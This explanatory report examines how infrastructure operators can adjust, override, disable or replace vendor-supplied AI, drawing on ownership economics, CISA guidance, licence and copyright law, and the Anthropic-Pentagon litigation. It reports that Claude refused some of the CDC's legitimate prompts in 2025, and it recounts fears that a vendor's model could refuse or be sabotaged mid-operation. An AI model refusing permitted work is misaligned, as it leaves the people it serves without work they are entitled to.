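# Ownership and vendor dependence as obstacles to adjusting or overriding third-party AI in critical infrastructure

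## Operators, vendors and the ways of intervening in an AI system

Many of the organisations that run power grids, waterworks, transport networks and hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) developed by an outside supplier. The supplier usually keeps ownership of the system and often runs it on its own computers. If the system starts to give bad results because of a flaw, a bias or an attack, the organisation responsible for the service may have to work around it or wait for the supplier to fix it. An organisation needs access to an AI model to change it, but can overrule the model without that access if it controls the equipment the model acts on and engineers built that equipment to run without the model.

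Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives the American legal definition, which is based on how debilitating the loss of a system would be for the country. The US government divides these systems into 16 sectors and gives four functions (transport, water, energy and communications) a special status because many other sectors stop when these fail. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that the European Union lists 11 sectors. Electricity, water, transport and health appear on both lists.

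The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the AI system; EU law calls it the "deployer". The vendor is the company that supplies the system to the operator. A third-party AI system is one that the operator uses but did not develop.

### What AI does in infrastructure

Physical infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve or the screens in a control room. When OT fails, it can lose data or money, as office computing can, but it can also flood a street or injure someone.

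*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the fullest official account of where AI fits into operational technology (OT). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. The guidance groups uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into layers, from the machinery up to the head office.

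| Level | What sits there | What AI does or could do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move things | Supplies the readings from which models learn |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Runs light, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
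| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past readings, and systems that manage a whole site | Predicts maintenance needs and recommends actions to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Automates office work, detects intrusions, analyses data exported from the plant |

The table includes both established and potential uses, so a listed use may not be in service anywhere. Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast or classify, are typical of levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text, belong mostly to levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners advise strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions in OT.

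*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report by Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), dates one use of AI, scanning security logs for anomalies, to the 1990s. The team found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT) in the finance, water and energy reports they reviewed, and could not tell how many operators used AI or for what.

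### How widely operators use it

Better figures on AI use now exist, but they rarely measure its use in control systems. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utility companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, against 20.0% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*; in transport and storage the share was generally below 12%. The all-company figure covers firms with at least ten employees and was 13.5% a year earlier, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports. These statistics count any use of AI, so a water company whose press office drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one with a model in its pumping stations. For electricity and utility companies, 34% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share using AI for control, though the true share could be higher because a company may not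 know that a controller it bought contains a model.

For its *AI in Energy Report 2026* (2026), researched in autumn 2025, the consultancy Berkeley Research Group (BRG) surveyed 100 energy executives. Of these, 95% reported that they had implemented AI to a large or moderate extent, but only about 40% of companies used it in core operations, according to ColoradoBiz's *40% of energy companies using AI, BRG report finds* (2026). A few months earlier, National Grid Partners, the investment arm of a large utility, had surveyed 166 utility leaders, according to Utility Dive. The trade publication Enlit reports that 96% of them called AI a strategic priority and 4% had a mature, well-funded programme. The two surveys probably do not conflict much, because "implemented" is a much lower bar than "mature".

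Among utilities, 62% use AI to forecast demand and 53% to monitor equipment and predict maintenance, according to L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*. Verdantix's *Market Insight: AI In Grid Operations* reports growth in forecasting and planning but only limited use in real-time autonomous control. All of these surveys and market reports come from firms that sell advice on technology or invest in it, so the percentages are somewhat suspect. It is still plausible that AI on the grid mostly advises people and seldom controls equipment directly, and this fits the official guidance.

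A better survey exists for hospitals, and it also covers who supplied the AI. In the US government brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of acute-care hospitals reported in 2024 that they used predictive AI integrated with their electronic health record, up from 66% the year before. Most used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Of the users, 80% had AI from their record system's vendor, 52% from other companies and 50% from their own developers (a hospital could have all three). Predictive AI was in use at 90% of the leading record vendor's customers, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. Part of that gap may exist because larger hospitals use more AI, but many hospitals seem to have got their AI along with a system they already had. About half of the hospitals approached answered the survey, and the figures are weighted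 to correct for that.

### From the model developer to the operator

A hospital that gets its AI with its record system deals with one company, but several more may be involved. A model developer trains the model, producing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A cloud host supplies the computers on which the model runs. The vendor turns the model into a product and signs the contract. An integrator connects the product to meters, control systems or patient records. The operator, in this case the hospital, uses the product. One firm can fill several of these roles, and a large equipment maker may fill all of them except operator.

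The operator usually has a contract with only the nearest one or two companies in the supply chain. When a dispatcher or a nurse notices a model error, the complaint has to go back along the chain until it reaches someone who can change the model and has a reason to. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to explicitly define the roles of the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, and to ask vendors where the models in their products run.

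They also say that, instead of buying a finished system, an operator can have a vendor tailor one or can build its own. Only an in-house system, they say, gives the operator complete control over design. Building one takes staff and data that a small utility will not have, and buying was already the common choice in 2021, when 53% of the EU enterprises that used AI had bought ready-made commercial software or systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

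Third-party AI reaches the operator in four forms.

*Embedded AI* comes inside a device or control product that the operator buys as a whole. Equipment makers already build in models that predict, for example, changes in grid frequency. The operator owns the product but may never see the model, and the AI may need an internet connection to work.

A vendor can also *license a model to run on site*, on the operator's own servers. The model can then keep working when the outside connection fails, and the operator can probably decide when to install updates. However, the licence and technical locks often prevent the operator from altering the model, even though it holds the file.

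A *hosted model* runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers. The operator sends data over a network and gets results back. The operator never receives the weights, and the vendor can change the model between requests.

Finally, the vendor may have *built its product on another company's general model*, typically a large language model, by adding instructions, data and perhaps some further training. The vendor is then itself a customer, and may be unable to correct the underlying model or keep an old version running, even if it is willing to. This is most likely with generative tools, because few vendors train their own large language models. TechTarget's *Survey: A third of U.S. hospitals are early adopters of genAI* reports that in 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals were early adopters of generative AI integrated with the health record.

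The forms overlap. A "smart" controller that loses its AI functions without the vendor's cloud is, for practical purposes, hosted. An operator therefore cannot rely much on the product's label and needs to know where the model runs when it is needed and who can change it.

### Adjusting, overriding, disabling and replacing

A fictional electricity distributor helps to distinguish the possible interventions. It serves 400,000 customers through 120 feeders, the local supply lines that branch out from its substations. The distributor has bought a hosted model that scores each feeder from 0 to 100 for the harm that disconnecting it would cause. When power is short and the distributor has to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid, it disconnects the feeders with the lowest scores first. The distributor owns the switches, but the scores come from the vendor's computers. If the scores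 are missing or the distributor does not trust them, it can use a fallback, meaning the manual procedure or conventional automation that takes over from an AI system. In this case, the distributor would disconnect feeders in turn from a fixed rotation list.

Suppose one evening the distributor must cut ten feeders. Feeder 37 has a score of 12, which puts it among the ten lowest. The dispatcher knows that several people on that line depend on breathing machines at home, so she takes feeder 37 off the list and cuts the feeder with the eleventh-lowest score instead.

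She has *overridden* the system, which means she has blocked a particular output or replaced it with another, before or while it takes effect. She did this without the vendor's help. But she has not adjusted the system, so at the next shortage feeder 37 will score 12 again, and a colleague who does not know the street will cut it. The override also left the shortage as large as before, so some 3,300 other customers lost their supply in place of the ones she spared.

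*Adjusting* the system means changing how it behaves, by retraining, reconfiguring or correcting it. The vendor might retrain the model on data that include medical equipment in homes, or the product might have a setting for the weight of medical need that the distributor could raise by itself. Either change would make feeder 37 score higher from then on, without anyone having to remember it. Both changes are made inside the vendor's system, and the second is possible only if the vendor chose to offer the setting.

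If the dispatcher suspects that many of the scores are wrong, she can *disable* the system, that is, stop it from acting at all while the infrastructure goes on working. The distributor then ignores the scores and cuts feeders by the rotation list. The model may continue to compute scores on the vendor's servers, but they no longer determine which feeders are cut. An outage at the vendor would have much the same effect in the control room, except that nobody at the distributor would have decided it. If the distributor had thrown its rotation list away, turning off the scores would hardly count as disabling the system, because the distributor would have no orderly way to share out a shortage.

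To *replace* the system is to switch permanently to something else, such as a rival's product, the distributor's own model, or a simple formula based on customer records. Replacement ends the problems with this model but may lead to the same problems with another vendor. It is also too slow to help on the evening of the shortage, because someone has to connect and test the new system before anyone relies on it.

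Some cases are harder to classify. If the distributor writes a rule into its own switching software that feeder 37 must never be cut before the others, the rule is a standing override, not an adjustment. It changes every later result, but the model's score is still 12, and the rule protects only the feeders it names. If the distributor corrects an error in the customer records it sends to the vendor, the score may improve, but the model treats its inputs exactly as it did before. Repairing the data is worthwhile, but it is none of the four interventions.

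A person can override an AI system only if there is time to act. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a system that acts under supervision, where a person may interrupt it ("human-on-the-loop"), from one that cannot proceed without a person's approval ("human-in-the-loop"). In both, the dispatcher can prevent the system from cutting power to feeder 37. If she is busy with something else, the supervised system cuts the power because she did not object, while the system that needs her approval leaves the feeder on and the overload continues. Neither arrangement works for tasks that take milliseconds, such as balancing loads on a grid, because no one can react in time. For these tasks, Sharma and Pursiainen accept operation without routine human intervention, but only within safety limits and with fallbacks that engineers have set beforehand.

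## What ownership of an AI system decides, and who should hold it

The dispatcher took feeder 37 off the list without needing anyone's permission because the distributor owns the switches, but she would have had to ask the vendor to change the feeder's score because the vendor owns the model. People use "owns" for at least four different things, and each can belong to a different company.

### Four things people call ownership

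*Legal title* is the set of legal rights over code and weights, chiefly the rights to license them and to forbid copying. *Possession* means having a working copy on one's own computers. *Rights in data* cover the records that the operator supplies and sometimes extend to a model that the vendor tunes on them. The *power to decide* is the authority to choose what is done with the model, such as whether to retrain it, go back to an earlier version or restrict its use.

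Legal title alone can be of little use. Suppose the distributor pays for a custom model and the contract gives it ownership, but the vendor trains the model on other utilities' data, keeps the weights on its own servers and reserves all decisions about updates. If the vendor then goes out of business, the distributor still owns the model but cannot access it.

A company can also possess a model without owning or controlling it. A model embedded in a substation controller is on the distributor's property, but the maker may have trained it on its own data and kept both legal title and the right to make every decision about it.

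Rights in data are separate from rights in a model trained on it. A hospital that lets a vendor tune a model on its patient records keeps its rights in the records, so it can take them to another vendor. But the first vendor may still own the tuned model, run it on its own computers and change it whenever it likes. Any claim the hospital has on the model depends on the contract, and if the hospital never raised the issue, it probably has none.

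Finally, the distributor could have only the power to decide. Its contract for a hosted model might let the distributor's duty engineer give orders in a declared emergency and require the vendor to carry them out. The distributor would then control a model that it neither owns nor holds, and for which it supplied no training data. In an emergency, this power is the most useful of the four, and some economists define ownership by it.

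### Residual control rights

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a 1986 paper by the economists Grossman and Hart, divides contractual rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every right is costly, so it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights. The paper defines ownership as the purchase of these residual rights, which let the owner decide anything about the asset that the contract has not settled.

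The distributor's contract might give it specific rights to scores within two seconds, 99.9% uptime and quarterly retraining of the model. Suppose a storm then destroys the radio links to thousands of electricity meters. The model treats a meter that sends no data as an empty house, so it gives its lowest scores to the feeders that the storm hit hardest, and the distributor is about to cut power to those first. The vendor is still meeting the contract's terms, because the scores arrive on time and the service is running. No clause settles whether the vendor must go back to an older version that night, so that decision is a residual right, which belongs to the vendor.

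Grossman and Hart argue that when one party buys residual rights, the other loses them, and that this loss always causes some distortion, so it does not follow that the customer should own everything. In their model, one firm should buy another only when control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers that of the seller's. The vendor would have less reason to improve the AI model if the distributor owned it, but the distributor has less reason to train people who understand it while the vendor owns it. Hart, who developed the economic model further with John Moore, writes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that residual control rights are like any other good in having a best allocation, which is sometimes a single owner and sometimes a split between several.

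*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) offers a related model of contracting out, which compares a private contractor with a government employee who does the same job. The contractor has a stronger incentive both to improve the service and to cut its cost. It usually cuts costs too far, because it ignores the damage to any quality that the contract cannot specify. The paper applies the model to prisons. For an AI vendor, one such quality is perhaps whether the engineer on call at night knows the model well enough to repair an odd fault. A contract can require that someone answers the phone, but it can hardly require that this person is skilled, so the vendor can save money on engineers without breaching the contract.

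The model also implies that bringing the work in-house weakens the incentive to improve it. Hart and his co-authors explain this by simply assuming that government providers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes that explanation and traces the weak incentives of government managers to their lack of control rights, which makes it rational for their funders to be more lenient with their budgets. Under either explanation, a publicly owned utility with its own AI team should probably expect weak incentives.

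*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* raises a more basic objection, which is that the theory assumes residual rights are perfectly enforced. Real assets have many attributes, and it costs money to measure them and to keep others from using them without permission. Foss and Foss (1999) likewise reject the idea that ownership consists of residual rights alone. AI systems support this criticism, because a right to decide has little value to someone who can't carry out the decision. If only the vendor's engineers can install a new version, they will in practice decide when that happens, even if the contract gives the decision to the distributor. The distributor can likewise stop following the scores, whatever the contract provides.

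### The argument against vendor control

Residual rights are the basis of an argument that operators of critical infrastructure should not leave control of a model to its vendor:

1. No contract foresees every fault.
2. When a fault falls outside the contract, the owner of the model decides what to do about it.
3. The vendor owns the model.
4. The vendor bears only part of the harm that the fault causes.
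5. So in an unforeseen emergency the decision falls to a party with too little reason to act.

Suppose an emergency repair during the storm would cost the vendor $200,000 and prevent the bad scores from doing $1 million of harm to the distributor and its customers. The repair is worth making. But if the vendor bears only 10% of the harm, through refunds and lost goodwill, waiting costs it $100,000, so it waits. In general, a repair that costs *c* and prevents harm *H* is worth making when *c* < *H*, but a vendor that bears a share *s* of the harm gains from it only when *c* < *sH*. When *c* is between *sH* and *H*, a vendor that follows its own interest doesn't fix a fault that it should.

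Contracts will almost certainly leave some faults out, especially for a system whose makers cannot list the inputs it will get wrong. The parties can cover unforeseen faults as a class with a clause that lets the operator decide in any emergency, but such a clause only moves the residual rights to the operator. Somebody still has to make the decision, and the parties may disagree about whether a given situation counts as an emergency.

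It is less certain that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Courts can fill gaps in the contract and regulators can give orders, but probably not before the storm has passed. Until then, whoever can act decides, which for a hosted model is the vendor. Nobody may be able to act on a licensed copy in the distributor's control centre, because the vendor cannot access it and the distributor has neither the right nor the tools to alter it.

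The vendor also does not always own the model. Some hospitals, for example, build their own predictive AI, and the argument does not apply to those systems. In other cases the vendor has built its product on another company's model. The decision then falls to a developer with which the operator has no contract, which leaves the operator worse off than the argument assumes.

Most of the doubt concerns the vendor's share of the harm, *s*. A vendor that lets a city lose power will struggle to sell to other cities, so its reputation raises *s*. Reputation has the most effect when outsiders can see the fault and trace it to the vendor. In the storm, customers would see a power cut in bad weather, and it might take an investigation to discover that the scores were wrong. Legal liability also raises *s*, but only up to any cap in the contract, and further harm above the cap costs the vendor nothing.

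The number of customers with the same fault matters even more. If 50 distributors use the model and the storm fault threatens all of them, the vendor's exposure is 50 times $100,000, or $5 million, and it will spend the $200,000 immediately. If the fault arises only from this distributor's unusual meters, the exposure stays at $100,000. The argument is therefore weak for faults that many customers share and much stronger for a fault peculiar to one operator, particularly a small one that the vendor can afford to lose.

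A vendor may also refuse to act for a good reason. Its engineers know what else a hurried change could break, and the distributor mostly does not. Refusing to change the model during a storm is therefore poor evidence that the vendor cares too little. The distributor has more at stake but understands the model less, so giving it the decision is not obviously an improvement.

The biggest gap in the argument is that the distributor owns the plant, so it can ignore the scores and cut feeders by its rotation list. If this clumsier method does $150,000 of harm each evening instead of $1 million, a $200,000 emergency repair is not worth making for a single night, and the vendor is right to wait until morning. But if the fault lasts, the repair pays for itself on the second evening, while the vendor, which bears only $15,000 of harm per evening, has no financial reason to make it until the fourteenth.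 The argument therefore holds for faults that persist and for any operator that has not maintained its fallback, but it fails for a short emergency when the operator has a working one.

### The case for vendor control

Vendors' best argument for keeping control is that they have tested a particular model with particular software and settings. If the distributor alters the model so that silent meters no longer count as empty houses, nobody knows how the altered version will rank feeders in a heatwave. This is a good reason to keep the distributor's staff from editing a live model, but not to stop them from refusing a new version or returning to an old one that the vendor tested and the distributor has run for a year.

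Central control also lets the vendor fix a fault for all its customers at once. The vendor hears about faults from all of them, including some that a single operator would meet once in a decade. If 50 distributors each had their own variant, the vendor would have to repair and test 50 models, and security fixes would arrive late. The main drawback is that a faulty repair also reaches everybody. An operator who can delay an update for a few days and watch what happens elsewhere keeps most of the benefit, but stays exposed during the delay if the update closes a security hole.

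Vendors also want to keep their model weights secret, because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. A small waterworks is probably an easier place to steal them from than the developer's data centre. A thief could sell the model or study it for weaknesses that affect every other customer. This argument applies to operators who want to adjust the model themselves or keep it running without the vendor, but hardly at all to those who want to overrule it.

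Vendors also set limits on misuse, because a vendor may know that its model is unfit for some purpose, or may not want to take part in it, and customers do not always have good intentions. But these limits also block legitimate work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, in 2025 when the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to enable the use, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome, but the agency had needed the vendor's help. A hospital would want to find such limits by testing before an outbreak, and to have another way of doing the work.

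Many operators also lack the skill to change a model safely. A rural water company may not employ any programmers, so it could use a right to retrain only by hiring someone else, such as an integrator or a rival vendor. That helps with a fault that lasts for months. When a fault needs fixing immediately, there is no time to find anyone, and the company is better off with staff who can run the pumps by hand.

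These points mostly support vendor control over the model's internals. They give much weaker support for vendor control over whether an output takes effect, when a new version goes live, or when the system stops acting. A split like the one Hart describes therefore seems sensible, with the vendor deciding how the model works and the operator deciding what it may do to the plant. The weakness of this arrangement is long-lasting faults, which the operator can only work around. To get them fixed, the operator needs contractual promises of repair or another way to press the vendor.

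### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense went to court over who decides how a customer may use a model. The case shows how much control a vendor keeps after it delivers a model, but it only partly applies to a power company, because the customer was the military and the dispute was about permitted uses, not about repairing a fault.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not questioning the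 military's operational expertise. This argument relies on the vendor knowing its models better than the customer does, although the company also said that dropping the limits would go against its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over them. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in an internal memo that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued more generally that a vendor of mission-critical AI that reserves control over lawful uses leaves its customer uncertain about what it can do. A grid operator might share this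 worry.

In Grossman and Hart's terms, Anthropic's two restrictions were specific rights, written where the customer could read them. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" was a claim to the residual rights over use, since it would have let the department decide on any use the law does not forbid. The most awkward episode for Anthropic falls between these two kinds of rights. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, an infrastructure operator should avoid exceptions that depend on a phone call to the vendor, because it may need one in the middle of the night.

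On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department did so in March under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

In the California case, the evidence contradicted the fear that Anthropic could shut down a model in mid-operation. Anthropic's head of public sector testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they put it into use. This testimony came from an interested party, but the government did not rebut it, and its lawyers instead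 raised the concern that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. The department was protected because it had the model on its own systems, so a utility that uses a hosted model lacks this protection.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the statute in that case covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms. The judge added that the department could choose another vendor and remove Claude through ordinary procurement. Switching vendors is a real but slow remedy for a customer with other suppliers waiting, as Hegseth said his department had. The department gave its own staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

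A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, and that otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful terms it dislikes. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions in her own case, so the two rulings conflict less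 than their results suggest.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. It also relied on the model's past refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority accepted that the department reasonably feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

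Whether or not the majority read the statute correctly, it is right that training gives a developer control that continues after it hands over the model. The customer's copy keeps whatever limits the developer trained into it. But this is true of every developer's models, including those of developers that publish no restrictions, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Operators can plan around limits they know about, so undisclosed limits are the greater risk, and only testing will find them.

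The ruling could reach well beyond AI developers. According to the National Law Review article, the majority's reading could make a software company count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who does not pay or send out updates. Nearly every vendor of hosted software can do both. The statute concerns federal purchasing, so a water company cannot use it to blacklist a supplier, but the company can ask about both powers before it signs and try to limit them in the contract.

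In California the permanent injunction against one designation stands, but the other designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and the department can go on excluding Claude from its contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case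 Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

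## Why an operator often cannot change a vendor's model

Even the Pentagon, which keeps its copy of Claude on its own systems, has to take the model as Anthropic trained it. A power company usually has less control over its vendor's model. Suppose that in the week after the storm, the distributor decides to correct its scoring model so that it no longer treats a meter that sends no data as an empty house. The fault may be a single line of code that replaces missing readings with zeros. A programmer at the vendor could probably fix that in an afternoon, but the distributor may never be able to, for reasons that are only partly technical.

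### Weights, data and tools

To change a model, engineers need a copy of its weights, data to train it on, the software that built it, somewhere to test the result and a way to install it.

Some hosts let customers train a private variant of a hosted model through an online interface, so an operator can sometimes adjust a model without receiving its weights. However, the host decides which models to offer and can end the service. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and retrain, so sharing weights is technically possible. Vendors mostly withhold them by choice, for commercial reasons and to keep one tested version in service.

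The distributor also lacks the data to retrain the scoring model well. The vendor trained it on records from many utilities and will not share one customer's records with another. The distributor's own records of six storms in ten years across 120 feeders give it 720 examples at most, and nobody recorded how much harm each disconnection would have done, which is what the model has to predict. Retraining on so few cases may also make the scores worse on ordinary days. The vendor's data are incomplete too. In their guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), CISA and its partners list rare safety-related cases among the things that are hard to capture in data, and they say that capturing them takes the expertise of the operator's own staff.

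The distributor also lacks the software around the model, so it sees only that the storm-hit feeders got low scores. It can run limited tests, such as sending the vendor pairs of records that are identical except that one has a missing reading and the other has a zero. If the scores always match, the code that prepares the data is probably replacing missing readings with zeros. The distributor still cannot edit that code, and most faults are harder to locate. CISA and its partners warn that when people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions, they have trouble diagnosing and correcting its errors, and recovery takes longer.

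When a model comes inside a device, it is part of the firmware, the software stored in the device. Many makers sign their firmware with a secret digital key, and the device will not start if the signature does not match. Signing protects against attackers who try to install their own firmware, but it is just as effective at preventing the owner from changing the model.

Finally, someone has to test the altered model before it affects a real grid. CISA and its partners recommend starting with rough tests on separate equipment, moving on to realistic tests that include actual control hardware, and only then trying the system in production. A large utility may have a laboratory for this, but a small one may have no spare controller and cannot set up a second copy of the model if it is hosted.

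The table shows what an operator can usually reach under each form of supply. A good contract can improve on it.

| | Embedded in a device | Licensed to run on site | Hosted | Built on another company's general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In the device, usually locked | On the operator's server, often encrypted | No access | No access, and perhaps none for the vendor |
| Settings | Those the maker exposes | Often many | Those the vendor exposes | Some of the vendor's, none of the developer's |
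| Thresholds for alarms or actions | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, if the operator's own software applies them | Yes for numerical scores, rarely for text |
| Inputs | Partly, through the sensors wired to the device | Yes | Yes, whatever the operator sends | Yes, but the vendor adds its own instructions |
| Outputs | Only if they pass through a separate controller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version | Can often refuse an update, but not always go back | Usually | The vendor decides, unless the contract fixes a version | The developer decides, and the vendor can at most delay |
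| Off switch | Only if the maker provided one for the AI alone | Yes | Yes, by ignoring the results | Yes, by ignoring the results |

A hosted model is the hardest kind for an operator to alter, but its results are fairly easy to ignore if the operator's own equipment acts on them. An embedded model can be hard to alter and also be hard to ignore, because the model and the controls may be in the same locked device. CISA and its partners advise operators to agree with the vendor on when AI features can be disabled, and to keep control over disabling them.

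The alarm threshold is often the only part of a model's behaviour that an operator can adjust, and adjusting it has a limited effect. A hospital's model might score patients from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and raise an alarm at 60. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 50, it will catch more sick patients but get more false alarms. If the model gives a very sick patient 30 and a healthy one 45, no threshold can catch the first without also raising an alarm for the second. To rank the two patients correctly, the vendor would have to change the model, or the hospital would have to correct the scores afterwards.

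### Staff who can retrain and check a model

An operator with full technical access to a model still needs staff who can change it. CISA and its partners warn that operational technology staff may misread an AI system's output and may not know how to troubleshoot a malfunction. Some hospitals employ developers who build predictive AI, but those developers know their own models, and repairing a vendor's model without its documentation is a different task.

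An operator can hire an integrator to retrain a model. It is harder to hire someone to decide whether the new version is safe, because that takes knowledge of both statistics and the particular plant. The decision also requires many past cases. Suppose a distributor's old model misses one dangerous case in 100 and the altered one misses two. If the distributor tries both on 100 past dangerous cases, it should expect a difference of one miss, which could easily be chance. It would need a thousand or more such cases to be reasonably sure, and it does not have that many on record.

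A vendor can pool cases from all its customers, so it can gather enough to test a change to the model much sooner than a single distributor can. But if the distributor's meters are unlike any other customer's, the vendor would learn little about them from the pooled tests, and the two companies would need each other to check the change properly.

### Licences and lost warranties

An operator that has the model's weights and staff able to change them may still have agreed not to modify the model. Commercial software licences commonly forbid customers to modify the product or to reverse engineer it (work out how it functions from the finished product). Many also forbid customers to let a third party do so, which means the operator cannot have its integrator do the work either.

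The terms for hosted models often also ban using the outputs to train a competing model. Without that ban, the distributor could record a few years of inputs and scores and train a rough imitation, which it would be free to correct. This would replace the vendor's model rather than adjust it, but it might be the distributor's quickest way to get a model it can change.

A customer that modifies the product anyway may lose its warranty and its right to support, even for parts it did not change. Suppose the distributor corrects how the model treats silent meters, and a month later the model ranks feeders badly in a heatwave. The vendor blames the change. The distributor can hardly prove that the fault was there all along, because it does not have the training data or the build tools. The same problem weakens its claim over any later fault.

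### Copyright law and software locks

In the United States, an operator that bypasses a software lock may be breaking the law. Section 1201 of the copyright statute forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and some courts apply it even when no copyright infringement follows.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions. Under the current ones, which run from October 2024 to October 2027, owners may break digital locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify motor vehicles, and to diagnose, maintain or repair medical devices. Researchers may break them to test security in good faith. In the 2024 round, applicants also asked for an exemption to repair commercial and industrial equipment, which would have covered the controllers that run pumps and substations. The Librarian granted it only for retail-level food preparation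 equipment, such as a restaurant's ice-cream machine, so a waterworks has no matching permission to break the lock on its pump controller.

The medical exemption arguably does not let a hospital retrain a model that arrived biased. The rule defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, and such a model already meets them. The security exemption helps an operator find a flaw but does not clearly allow it to run a corrected version. A permanent exception for information-security work by government bodies might cover a city-owned waterworks that closes a security hole, but is unlikely to cover one that corrects a bias. The temporary exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock. Selling tools or services designed for that purpose remains illegal, which is a serious drawback for operators that have no programmers and need to hire them.

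Section 1201 matters little for hosted models, because the distributor has no locked copy of the model and breaking into the vendor's computers is a crime under other laws. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024, when it recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI. It reasoned that the obstacles applicants described came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

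EU law gives more rights to a customer that has a copy of the software. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment office, used applications that contained software from Top System. When some of them malfunctioned, Selor decompiled part of the software, turning machine code back into code programmers can read, to switch off a faulty function. Top System sued. In *Top System* (case C-13/20), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, and that disabling a function can count as a correction. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires. The contract can set terms for correcting errors, for example by making the supplier responsible for repairs, but it cannot rule out error correction altogether.

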